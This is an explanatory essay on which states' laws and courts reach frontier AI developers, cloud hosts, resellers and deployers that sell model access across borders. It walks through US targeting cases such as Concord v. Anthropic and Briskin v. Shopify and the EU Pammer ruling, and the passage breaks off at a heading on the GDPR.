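# Jurisdiction over AI services delivered through APIs and intermediaries

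## How a frontier model reaches its users, and what jurisdiction means

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and events. It is seldom disputed when a company, its customer and the event at issue are all in one country. With frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, they are often in different countries. A company can train a model in California, run it in an Irish data centre and sell access to a software firm in India, without learning that the person typing questions into the Indian firm's product lives in Brazil. Each of the four countries has some connection with the service and might want to regulate it or let its courts hear a lawsuit about it.

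Courts and regulators rely mainly on two tests to sort out such claims, both much older than AI. The targeting test is whether the company aimed at the state's market, and the effects test is whether conduct abroad had consequences inside the state. The answers depend on who sold what to whom and on what the seller knew, so this section describes the supply chain first.

### From developer to end user

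The developer is the company that trains the model. It picks the training data, tests the model before release and writes the rules of use. As long as the model stays on servers under its control, it can also alter the model, filter requests or close a customer's account. It is less able to know what customers do with the product. The developer of a single-purpose system, such as a credit-scoring tool, usually works with the customer and knows what the tool is for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this no longer holds for general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee many of their eventual uses. They add that the developers of these models are few and powerful and keep control of what they release, so their distance from the harm does not excuse them altogether.

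The cloud host comes next. This is a company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which rents out the computers that models run on. The big hosts also sell models through marketplaces, where a business can choose a model and pay for it on its existing cloud bill. The host therefore knows the business customer, its billing address and the data centre handling the requests. It may also collect the customer's payments. At the end of 2025 Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese press account of a draft share prospectus.

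A reseller buys access and passes it on, perhaps bundled with technical support or rival models. The reseller knows its buyers, but the developer may see only the reseller's account. In that case, a contract term such as a ban on use in a particular country works only if the reseller copies it into its own contracts and checks that its buyers comply.

The deployer is the business that builds the model into a product or uses it in its work. It decides most of the facts that a judge would later want to know, including the product's languages, currency and advertising, the countries where it is sold, and the instructions that shape the model's answers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can remedy harm caused by AI, places user-facing firms such as the chatbot company Character.AI at the boundary between AI systems and the public. Deployers can also fine-tune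 the model, which means training it further on their own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on proprietary legal data. In such arrangements, the developer supplies the computing as well as the base model, so it remains involved after the sale.

The end user may well not know which model answered her, who trained it or what country it runs in.

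One company can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator. A cloud host may also train its own models and sell finished applications. Each party in the chain controls part of it, often without seeing the rest. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a client adds safeguards and company knowledge, and users then shape it by talking to it.

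### Chatbot, API and open weights

How much the developer knows about the end user depends largely on which of three routes the model takes.

If the developer runs its own chatbot, it deals with the user directly. It has her account, the network address of her device and, if she pays, her card details. It can refuse sign-ups from a country. Some people will disguise their location, but the developer will still find it hard to claim that it had no idea where its customers were.

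An API, or application programming interface, lets a deployer's software send requests to a model that the developer runs. The developer usually sees an account, a billing address and the deployer's server. The end user's device contacts that server, which then contacts the developer, so a request that seems to come from Frankfurt may have started in Lagos. The language of a prompt or a street name in it may hint at the user's location, but such hints are unreliable, and the deployer need not pass on anything better. If the deployer buys access through a cloud marketplace or a reseller, the developer may not have even the deployer's billing address. The developer chooses to accept some of this ignorance, since it could require its customers to declare which countries they serve and refuse those who will not answer. Nearly every case about API access is affected by the question of whether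 the law should treat a seller that never asked like one that could not have known.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. After the download, the developer sees no requests, holds no accounts and cannot switch the model off. The developer can attach a licence that forbids use in certain places, but would have to discover breaches some other way. Wang and colleagues consider cross-border problems worst for this route because the models are freely available everywhere. A cloud company or deployer can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it through an API, in which case the host, rather than the developer, has the accounts and the traffic.

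Intermediaries now handle a large share of the business. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before a planned share listing. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' report on the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Total revenue for that half-year was $16.286 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), which also draws on the filing, so the marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion.

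Anthropic earns less from direct sales to individuals than from API access. In 2025 it earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), another Chinese report on the draft. Payment by usage is a rough stand-in for API access, but the gap is wide. According to the same report, nearly two-thirds of sales were in the United States. That split presumably goes by the customer's location, so sales to an American software firm with users in forty countries would count as American.

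These figures cover one company, and revenue is not the same as use, since people on free chatbots bring in little or nothing. The figures also depend on accounting. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell through the large clouds but record those sales differently. Anthropic books the customer's full payment and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. By 龙's account, that cut came to about $351 million on $2.16 billion of cloud sales in 2025. Subtracting it lowers the cloud share only from 47% to roughly 43%.

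Anthropic books the full amount because it regards itself as the principal in the sale, meaning the party that sets the price and delivers the service. Accounting rules do not decide jurisdiction, but a developer that tells investors it is the seller might find it awkward to tell a foreign court that it only supplied a cloud company.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

One hypothetical case serves as the example throughout. A developer in state A sells API access to its model, and a software firm in state B uses it to build an assistant. A person in state C is harmed by using the assistant, for example by following its advice about a medicine and ending up in hospital. The case leaves out the cloud host and the reseller, which could add a fourth or fifth state.

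Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make its law apply to conduct or persons. State C uses it when its parliament passes a statute on AI assistants that covers foreign suppliers. Adjudicative jurisdiction, which American lawyers call personal jurisdiction, is a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. A court in C might have it over the software firm but not the developer. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, for example by seizing money, blocking a service or arresting someone. A state cannot exercise this power in another state's territory without that state's consent.

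A state can have one of these powers and lack another. A judge in C may hear the injured woman's claim and apply the law of B to it. A regulator in C may lawfully fine the developer and then find that the developer has no office, bank account or employee in the country.

The classic authority for the limit at the border is the Lotus case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided between France and Turkey in 1927. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, which sank. Eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore to give evidence and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine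 for manslaughter.

France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it needed only the absence of a rule forbidding it. The Court agreed with Turkey and found no breach. It said that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it, but that a state has "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitions, to apply its laws to acts abroad and let its courts hear cases about them.

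Treaties have since reversed the result for collisions at sea, and most international lawyers now think that a state needs a recognised link, such as territory, nationality or effects, before it can apply its law to conduct abroad. But the territorial limit on enforcement still stands. Turkey could try Demons only after his ship had brought him to a Turkish port, and the penal code article that France said the Turkish court had relied on even required that the foreigner be arrested in Turkey. If the Lotus had turned back to France, Turkey's legal claim would have been just as good but much harder to enforce. Similarly, state C may have a valid claim against a developer but struggle to enforce it if the developer keeps its staff, servers and money out of the state.

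The Lotus judgment also contains an early version of the argument between targeting and effects. The Court treated the Turkish ship as equivalent to Turkish territory, so the deaths counted as effects inside Turkey. One objection was that manslaughter is unintentional, and that Demons had directed no guilty intent at Turkish territory. The Court answered that the law punishes manslaughter for its effects more than for the offender's state of mind, although it left the point open as a matter of Turkish law.

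Targeting bases jurisdiction on evidence that a company aimed its activity at a state's market or residents. Typical evidence includes prices in the local currency or a local sales team, while a website that is merely accessible in the country is usually not enough.

The effects doctrine bases jurisdiction on the consequences that conduct abroad has inside a state. The company's aims matter less, but courts tend to require that the consequences be substantial, foreseeable or both.

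In the example, the software firm has probably targeted C if it advertised the assistant there. The developer may have targeted only B's software industry, in which case C's courts would not have jurisdiction over it under a strict targeting test. They could have jurisdiction under an effects test, since the injury happened in C, but that test may expose sellers to lawsuits in countries they did not know they were serving, which people who favour targeting think is unfair. However, there is some case for making a developer carry the risk if it profits from sales to everyone's users, and the injured woman had no say in how the companies arranged their contracts.

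The example raises four questions:

1. Whose law applies? A can regulate its own developer, B its own software firm, and C may want to protect its residents. Several of these laws can apply at once, and they may conflict.
2. Which court can hear the case? The answer may differ for each defendant, so the woman may be able to sue the software firm at home and have to go abroad to sue the developer.
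3. Who in the chain is answerable? Courts do not usually blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by telephone, as Wang and colleagues observe, and a developer can invoke the same idea. American product liability law, by contrast, can hold everyone in the chain of sale liable and leave them to divide the bill. A supplier of a mere component has a defence, but it presumes that a court can still tell the component from the finished product, and fine-tuning makes that hard.
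4. Whom can a state compel to comply? C can act against whatever is within its borders. That might be the software firm's local subsidiary, an app store that offers the assistant there or a data centre that runs the model, and it might not include the developer at all.

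## Targeting in United States courts

In the United States, the targeting test comes from the Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking anyone's property without due process of law. In *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court read this to mean that a state's courts cannot hear a case against an outsider that lacks "minimum contacts" with the state. Outsiders include companies from other U.S. states, such as a San Francisco company sued in Tennessee.

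Anyone may sue a company in its home courts over any dispute. For a corporation, home normally means the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. In every other state the plaintiff needs specific jurisdiction, which covers only disputes connected with what the company did there.

### The three-part test

The federal appeals court for California and its western neighbours sets out the usual form of the test in the Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025):

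1. The defendant must have made contact with the state deliberately. In contract disputes, courts ask whether it "purposefully availed" itself of the state, meaning that it chose to do business there and took the benefit of the state's laws. In disputes about intentional wrongs, they ask whether it "expressly aimed" its conduct at the state.
2. The claim must arise out of those contacts or relate to them.
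3. Hearing the case must be reasonable. Courts weigh such things as the burden on the defendant, the state's interest in the dispute, any conflict with the sovereignty of the defendant's home country, and whether another court could take the case.

The plaintiff must establish the first two points. The defendant must then present a "compelling case" that jurisdiction would still be unreasonable. Judges usually decide these questions at the start of a lawsuit from written submissions, and they resolve disputed facts in the plaintiff's favour. A finding of jurisdiction at that stage is provisional.

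The phrase "expressly aimed" comes from *Calder v. Jones* (1984). The actress Shirley Jones sued in California over a National Enquirer story whose reporter and editor lived in Florida. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the two had written about a Californian for a paper that circulated in California, knowing that she would suffer there. Lower courts turned this into an "effects test", under which the defendant must have committed an intentional act, aimed it expressly at the state and caused harm that it knew would fall there. Despite its name, this is a targeting test, because harm in the state is not enough without the aiming. It determines only where someone can sue, not whether a country can apply its statutes to conduct abroad because of the effects at home.

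The Court showed how much the aiming matters in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014). A police officer at Atlanta airport seized cash from two travellers on their way home to Nevada, then wrote an affidavit in Georgia to justify keeping it. They sued him in Nevada, where they had felt the loss. But the officer had never gone to Nevada or sent anything there, and the Court held that a plaintiff's own ties to a state do not connect the defendant with it. In a footnote, the justices left open whether and how online conduct creates contacts with a state. They have not yet returned to the question, so lower courts disagree about it.

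*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned how closely a claim must be connected to the defendant's contacts with a state. A driver died in Montana and a passenger was seriously injured in Minnesota, both in Fords that the company had first sold in other states. Ford agreed that it did plenty of business in Montana and Minnesota but argued that this business had not brought these particular cars there. The Court held that a claim need only "relate to" the defendant's contacts. Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states, and a company that serves a state's market for a product can expect to be sued there when the product injures a resident.

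### Goods that arrive through others

Ford had dealers in both states, but a component maker may have no one in the state where it is sued. The Supreme Court has twice failed to agree on a test for jurisdiction in such cases.

*Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987) arose from a motorcycle crash in California. The rider sued Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese maker of the tyre's inner tube, which sought indemnity from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The rider then settled, leaving only the indemnity claim between the two foreign companies. Eight justices found it unreasonable to make Asahi defend that claim in California.

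The justices split on whether Asahi had minimum contacts with California. Asahi had sold Cheng Shin at least 100,000 valves a year and knew that some would end up in the state. Justice Brennan and three colleagues thought that a regular flow of goods into the state was enough if the maker knew of it. Justice O'Connor and three others would have required further conduct aimed at the state, such as designing the product for its market, advertising or advising customers there, or selling through a distributor that had agreed to act as a sales agent there.

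In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers in a metal-shearing machine. The British manufacturer sold to the United States through an independent distributor in Ohio, and at most four machines, possibly only one, had reached New Jersey. Six justices found no jurisdiction, again without a majority for any one reason. Justice Kennedy, writing for four, said that the manufacturer had to target New Jersey specifically, and that predicting its goods would arrive there was not enough. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Alito, thought only that a single sale was not enough under existing cases. He asked what Kennedy's rule would mean for a company that sells to the whole world from a website, or through an intermediary such as Amazon. Justice Ginsburg and two others thought that a company that hires a distributor to sell throughout the United States targets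 every state where the distributor makes a sale.

A developer that sells through an API is in something like Asahi's position, since its model reaches the user inside another company's product. But unlike Asahi, which had no control over its valves once they shipped, the developer answers each user's questions from its own servers and can stop at any time. Software companies also routinely do some of the further things O'Connor looked for, such as running support desks and having cloud marketplaces sell on their behalf. In its favour, the developer may not know which states the deployer serves, and even Brennan's broader rule required awareness that the product was being marketed in the state.

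### Three API customers in Tennessee

In 2024 a federal judge in Nashville had to decide whether selling API access amounts to targeting a state. Eight music publishers had sued Anthropic there in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude would reproduce the lyrics on request. Only one of the publishers, Concord, was headquartered in Tennessee. Anthropic developed Claude in California, kept the training computers and data in Virginia and ran the model on servers in Iowa, according to Judge Waverly Crenshaw's opinion in *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2024).

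Copyright infringement counts as an intentional wrong, so Crenshaw used Calder's effects test. He assumed in the publishers' favour that Anthropic had acted intentionally and had harmed Concord in Tennessee. Jurisdiction then depended on whether Anthropic had aimed its conduct at Tennessee, and the publishers pointed to four contacts to show that it had.

Three of Anthropic's 261 employees worked from their homes in Tennessee: the head of product and business operations, a recruiter and a research engineer. Crenshaw found no sign that Anthropic had recruited them to work in Tennessee, asked them to live there or given them the job of building up business there. It had only allowed them to work from home. The head of product had promoted Claude on social media, but none of his posts mentioned Tennessee.

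The part of the ruling that matters most for the AI supply chain concerns the publishers' allegation that Anthropic had sold API access to three Tennessee companies. The publishers relied on *Cole v. Mileti*, a 1998 case in which the Sixth Circuit, the regional appeals court, let an Ohio plaintiff sue a former Ohio resident over a contract they had negotiated by phone and post. Crenshaw thought that case too unusual to help, because the parties had a long business history in Ohio and the dispute was about the contract itself. He preferred *Calphalon v. Rowlette* (2000), in which a sales agent covered Minnesota, Iowa, Nebraska and the Dakotas for an Ohio company. The agent dealt with Ohio only because the company was based there, and he would have taken the same job if it had been based elsewhere, so the Sixth Circuit called his contacts with the state fortuitous.

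Crenshaw saw Anthropic's API contracts the same way, with nothing to suggest that it had supplied the three companies because they were in Tennessee. The publishers themselves had said that Anthropic took applications from any business in the country that wanted to build Claude into its products.

The analogy is imperfect because the agent in *Calphalon* was selling in five other states, whereas Anthropic was selling to companies in Tennessee. A company willing to sell to anyone still knows who its customers are. But Crenshaw said that a court should look at the negotiations, the contract's terms and expected consequences, and the parties' actual dealings. The publishers had offered only the allegation that the contracts existed and a press statement in which Anthropic named one of the companies as a customer. A plaintiff who could show how much the three companies paid, or how many Tennesseans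 used their products, might have got further.

The website argument failed for a similar reason. Anyone in Tennessee could talk to Claude after giving a name, an email address and a phone number, and Claude could discuss Nashville hot chicken if asked. Courts in the Sixth Circuit place websites on a scale from passive pages to sites that do business with their visitors, and Crenshaw put Anthropic's site in the middle. He found no evidence of sales through the site to people in Tennessee, and added in a footnote that a few isolated sales would probably not be enough.

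The publishers tried to rely on *Neogen v. Neo Gen Screening* (2002), in which the Sixth Circuit had let a Michigan company sue a Pennsylvania laboratory that sent passwords to its Michigan customers. But the laboratory had regularly welcomed Michigan customers and expected a certain amount of business from them every year, and there was no such evidence for Anthropic. Anthropic has grown a great deal since 2024, so a plaintiff would now have a better chance of proving that it expects steady business from Tennessee.

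Crenshaw treated the publishers' last argument, that Claude delivered infringing lyrics to Tennessee users, as another way of saying that people could use Claude there. He transferred the case to the federal court in northern California instead of dismissing it, so the publishers lost some time and their choice of court. His ruling does not bind other judges.

### A payment form in California

Ten months later the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in a case against Shopify, a Canadian company that was just as indifferent to where its users were. Shopify supplies online shops with software for running their sites and taking payments. In June 2019 Brandon Briskin, who lived in California, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from a brand called IABMFG. The payment form carried the brand's name, but Shopify supplied it, received his details and placed tracking cookies on his phone. He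 sued in 2021, alleging a breach of his privacy.

A trial judge and then a three-judge appeals panel found no jurisdiction. A larger panel of eleven judges reheard the case and reversed in April 2025, by ten votes to one.

Shopify argued that its contact with Briskin was accidental because he chose to buy from a shop that happened to use its software. The majority disagreed because Shopify allegedly knew from its own location technology that his phone was in California, and went on to profit from the data. Shopify also argued that it ran a national business with no special interest in California, where only 8% of its merchants were. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had supported that argument by requiring "differential targeting", meaning some sign that the defendant had treated the state differently from others. The majority overruled them and held that a platform aims at a state when its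 contacts there are its "own choice and not 'random, isolated, or fortuitous'", even if it does the same everywhere else.

The judges distinguished *Walden* because the Georgia policeman in that case had sent nothing to Nevada, while Shopify had installed software on phones in California. They also cited *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine*, the 1984 case in which the Supreme Court let a plaintiff sue in New Hampshire although less than 1% of the magazine's circulation was there.

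Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, complains in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* that nobody can tell how far the ruling extends. On a narrow reading, it covers companies that knowingly process sales to customers in California, and many courts would already have accepted jurisdiction in such cases. On the broadest reading, any website operator that puts a file on a Californian's device has chosen to make contact with California, even without knowing where the user is.

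He also thinks Shopify could do nothing to avoid being sued in California. Few shops would want a payment supplier that refuses to serve California, and even if Shopify turned off its location tracking, it would still learn the customer's address at checkout. Worse, whether a state has jurisdiction now seems to depend partly on whether its law forbids the conduct, so a company would have to study the law of all fifty states to find out where it could be sued.

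The majority had anticipated part of this, reasoning that if national companies could avoid suits wherever they treated people alike, a business could direct its activities at all fifty states and be answerable in hardly any of them. When Shopify warned that it might face lawsuits in every state, the Ninth Circuit replied "That may be true, but not unfair", provided that its contacts elsewhere were like those in California. This is a good answer to the complaint about unfairness, but it does not tell a company with weaker contacts whether it can be sued. The majority said it was keeping an older requirement of "something more" than a website that people in the state can open, but it did not say how much more.

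Goldman returned to the case in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, after the trial court dismissed Briskin's claims in January 2026 with guidance for an amended complaint. Briskin had described Shopify's practices as of 2021 and assumed they were the same in 2019. Several claims also failed because Shopify's policies had told merchants to get customers' consent, which undercut the allegation that it had intentionally intercepted data. Goldman asks whether California still has jurisdiction if Shopify never broke California law. I think it ordinarily does, since a court needs jurisdiction before it can rule that a defendant did nothing wrong. But he is right that the Ninth Circuit changed the law based on allegations that later failed, and that Shopify paid for several years of litigation.

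### Following and resisting Briskin

The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, had already taken a stricter view in *Kenneth Hasson v. Fullstory Inc* (2024). The pizza chain Papa Johns had put code on its website that recorded what visitors did there. Freshfields' *If You’re Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026) explains that, for express aiming, the plaintiff at least had to allege that Papa Johns knew a visitor was in Pennsylvania before it sent the code to that visitor's browser. Hasson had not, so the claim against Papa Johns failed. But the judges sent the claim against FullStory, which supplied the code, back to the trial court to apply the ordinary test of purposeful availment, according to Midpage's case summary, *Kenneth Hasson v. Fullstory Inc*.

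The Third Circuit is less demanding when physical goods cross the border. In May 2026 it revived an artist's copyright suit against dozens of foreign entities because the trial judge had not properly considered their shipments to Pennsylvania, according to the legal news report Mealey's *3rd Circuit* (2026).

Courts in the West have reached mixed results. The law firm Dechert reports that a court in San Diego relied on *Briskin* to let a Californian sue a Missouri bank that had sent disputed data about him to credit agencies, and that a court in Washington State found no express aiming by an interactive website that had dealt with the state's residents.

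Two Ninth Circuit panels applied *Briskin* in nonprecedential rulings in the spring of 2026, and what the defendants knew was important in both. In *Tippsy, Inc. v. Tipsy, LLC* (2026), a trademark dispute, the New York defendant had made less than 0.1 per cent of its sales to Californians and had stopped those sales by the time it learned that the plaintiff existed. The panel found no jurisdiction because the defendant could not have known that it was causing harm in California. In *Gelasio v. Zafar* (2026), the panel found jurisdiction over a British resident and his Hong Kong company, which sold digital art. He had asked an investor for loans and secretly recorded him, knowing that the investor was in California. The defendants had also employed an engineer and a lawyer in the state.

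A third case from 2026, which may worry foreign software companies more, arose from a data breach at 3Commas, a foreign platform for trading cryptocurrency. The majority found jurisdiction in California, and Judge Miller dissented. DLA Piper's *Ninth Circuit expands personal jurisdiction over foreign tech platforms* (2026) reports his objections. He noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that they gave 3Commas a Californian billing address or even used the site from a Californian network address. He said the company's contract with Cloudflare, a San Francisco internet-services firm, did not establish minimum contacts by itself. He called the discussion of Californian law in its privacy policy only "weak evidence" of aiming at California. Any AI developer that buys services in California and publishes a detailed privacy policy has contacts of this sort. It is less clear whether the majority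 would have found jurisdiction on those two contacts alone.

### Perplexity in New York

AI developers seldom have as little presence in a state as Anthropic had in Tennessee. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the owner of the New York Post sued Perplexity in Manhattan. Perplexity is a San Francisco company whose "answer engine" replies to questions with text drawn from web sources. The court refused to dismiss or transfer the case, according to *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

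Perplexity rented an office in New York and employed staff there, including engineers who maintained the website through which the alleged copying took place. The engineers' work linked Perplexity's business in New York to the publishers' complaint. In Tennessee, by contrast, Anthropic had told the court that its three remote employees had no responsibility for training, developing or selling Claude. Perplexity also pitched its product at New York residents through a page that invited people to "Discover New York with Perplexity". The Tennessee case lacked a similar pitch to the state's residents.

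The judge also found jurisdiction under a separate provision of New York law covering wrongs committed elsewhere that cause injury in the state. The publishers had lost readers and licence fees in New York, and Perplexity should have expected that because it had tried to win customers there.

Perplexity's terms of use require disputes to go to California. The judge held that this did not bind the publishers, who had opened the site only to investigate their claims. Anthropic's terms contain a similar clause. Such clauses protect a developer from suits elsewhere by its own account holders, but not by people and companies outside the contract, who bring many of the copyright suits and may bring injury suits too.

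### Why a foreign developer is easier to sue

For claims under federal law, a foreign developer with no home state in the United States is usually less protected from suit there than an American one. Under Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can count a defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts have jurisdiction over it. The rule can never apply to Anthropic, because Delaware and California can always hear cases against it. A Chinese or French developer with a few customers in each of the fifty states may not have enough contacts with any one state but still have enough with the country as a whole. In several circuits, it can escape the rule only by naming a state that could hear the case. Federal law also lets plaintiffs sue a defendant from abroad in any district, so music publishers could have sued such a developer in Nashville.

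Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. used this approach against MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They allege that MiniMax trained on their films and produces close copies of their characters. Their complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), names the Shanghai company and a Singapore company that the studios say it controls. The Shanghai company contested jurisdiction. On 22 May 2026 Stanley Blumenfeld, a federal judge in Los Angeles, refused to dismiss the case.

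Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that Judge Blumenfeld required minimum contacts with the United States as a whole and found that an application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough at this stage. This contact is weak, because the application shows that the applicant meant to do business in the United States but has little to do with training a model on films. The judge may have to reconsider the question, since the ruling was provisional. According to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026), he wrote that the record contained "competing evidence that must be resolved in Plaintiffs’ favor at this stage".

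A foreign defendant must still have some contact with the United States. In March 2026 a federal court in northern California rejected a piracy claim by the broadcaster Dish against Innetra, a streaming company in Wales. Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer’s Alleged Piracy* (2026) reports that evidence-gathering found only two American subscribers, both of whom subscribed briefly. Any sizeable AI developer will have more American customers than that. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that a video site in Hong Kong had targeted the United States, partly because it had arranged for its pages to load faster there. A foreign developer that rents American servers to speed up its answers to American users is making much the same choice.

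*Briskin* also helps plaintiffs here. One of the decisions it overruled, *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), had protected a foreign website on the ground that its market was global rather than specifically American.

The Supreme Court may have loosened the limits further in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (June 2025), a suit by American victims of terrorist attacks in Israel and the West Bank against the organisation and the Palestinian Authority. Lower courts had dismissed such suits for lack of contacts with the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a statute under which the two bodies would accept jurisdiction if they continued certain payments to attackers or their families, or certain activities in the United States. The Court unanimously upheld the statute.

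The Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not impose the same limits on jurisdiction as the Fourteenth. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states, and the minimum-contacts test exists partly to stop one state from intruding on another. The Fifth Amendment restricts the federal government, which has no equal within the country to intrude on and can also act abroad. This matters to foreign companies because Rule 4(k)(2) allows whatever jurisdiction the Constitution allows. A federal court hearing a federal claim might now need less than minimum contacts with the United States.

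But the Court did not say how much less. The justices relied on the fact that the 2019 statute was narrow and served foreign policy. No comparable statute names AI developers, and Blumenfeld was still applying the minimum contacts test eleven months after *Fuld*. For now, plaintiffs can cite the ruling if a foreign developer's American contacts are weak. Even if they win a federal judgment, they may have to collect it abroad, because all the developer's money may be there.

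### The injured user in Tennessee and in California

Suppose the injured woman in the earlier example lives in Tennessee (state C), while the developer is still in state A and the software firm in state B.

Her claim against the software firm has a fair chance if she can prove that the firm has regular paying customers in Tennessee. Her claim against the developer looks hopeless on Crenshaw's reasoning, because Anthropic's three API customers in Tennessee were not enough and this developer's customer is outside the state. She would be claiming negligence or a defective product, so the court would ask about purposeful availment rather than express aiming, but a fortuitous contact fails both tests.

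*Ford* offers her a way around this problem. If the developer also sells its own chatbot to many people in Tennessee, she could argue that it serves the state's market for the same model and that her injury relates to that business, even though her copy came through B. The developer would reply that the software firm's assistant is a different product, and fine-tuning and added instructions would strengthen that reply. She would also need the evidence of regular chatbot sales that the publishers lacked.

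If C is California, the software firm almost certainly has to defend itself there, because its app runs on her phone and it probably knows where she is. The developer is a harder case. *Briskin* relied on the fact that Shopify's own code ran on the buyer's phone and reported the phone's location, whereas this developer sees only a server in B. The developer can argue that it had no part in the software firm's decision to sell in California, and she can reply that it chose to sell access without asking where its customers' users were. The Ninth Circuit still requires a seller of goods to have some control over distribution beyond putting them into the stream of commerce, and a developer that can cut off the software firm at any moment has more control than most sellers.

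On these facts alone, I expect she would narrowly lose. If the software firm passes on each user's city so that the model can find a nearby pharmacy, the developer knows it is answering someone in California, and the case begins to resemble Shopify's. The rule therefore gives developers a reason not to ask where users are. A developer that requires its customers to provide this information, perhaps for good safety reasons, collects the evidence that would let those users sue it.

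Rule 4(k)(2) does not help the hospital patient in either state. She is suing under state law, so she can rely only on the foreign developer's contacts with her own state. A film studio with a copyright claim, which arises under federal law, can rely on the developer's contacts with the whole country.

She might settle with the software firm, which could then ask the Californian court to order the developer to reimburse it. If both companies are foreign, the case would resemble *Asahi*, and the developer would have a strong argument that the dispute should be heard elsewhere.

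## Targeting in European and British law

Suppose now that the injured woman lives in Germany. Each EU statute sets its own reach, and there is no general test like minimum contacts, so the answer depends on whether her claim concerns a contract, her injury or the use of her personal data. Contract and data claims depend on targeting, while an injury claim depends mostly on where the harm happened.

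### Directed activity in consumer contracts

An EU regulation lets consumers sue a business in their home courts if the business "directs" its activities to their country and the contract falls within those activities. The business can sue them only there. The current version also applies to businesses from outside the EU, and Britain put a similar rule into its own legislation when it left the EU.

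*Peter Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG*, a December 2010 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, explains when a business with a website is directing its activities abroad. The court, which interprets EU law for national courts, was ruling on two joined Austrian disputes. In the first, Peter Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a voyage by freighter from Trieste to the Far East with a German shipping company, through a German intermediary's website. He refused to board because the ship did not match its description, and sued in Austria to get his money back. In the other, Oliver Heller, who lived in Germany, found the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria online, booked by email and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria, and he argued that only a German court could hear the claim.

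The Court held that the website and the trader's overall activity must show, before any contract, that the trader was "minded to conclude a contract" with consumers in the country concerned. It gave national courts a list of signs to weigh, which is not exhaustive:

- an activity that is international by nature, such as tourism
- directions to the business from other countries
- a language or currency other than the usual one in the trader's country, if customers can book in that language
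- telephone numbers with the international code
- payments to a search engine to bring in consumers from other countries
- a foreign domain name, such as .de for an Austrian hotel, or a neutral one such as .com
- mentions of customers from other countries

An email address on a trader's website is not enough to show that the trader targets consumers in another country, and neither is the use of the trader's ordinary language or currency. Text in German, for example, does little to show that an Austrian hotel wants guests from Germany.

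A website's accessibility is not enough either, because anyone can open it from anywhere, whatever its owner intended. A business that advertises abroad by post or on television, by contrast, has to choose the country and pay to reach it. The Court reasoned that if lawmakers had wanted the existence of a website to be sufficient, they would have said so. It also did not treat customers' ability to complete a purchase on the site as decisive, though the American judge in the Anthropic case gave this more weight.

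Pammer also concerned sales through an intermediary, which owned the website. The Court held that the shipping company could still have directed its activities to Austria, since the intermediary was acting on its behalf. The national court had to consider how the two companies were linked and whether the shipping company knew, or should have known, that the intermediary did business internationally, so failing to ask may not protect a seller.

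This would help a consumer who bought a developer's own chatbot through an agent. It would not help the woman in Germany sue the developer, because her contract is with the software firm, which sells its own product and does not act as the developer's agent. If the firm offers the assistant in German and takes payment in euros, she can probably sue the firm in Germany over the contract.

### Two triggers in the GDPR

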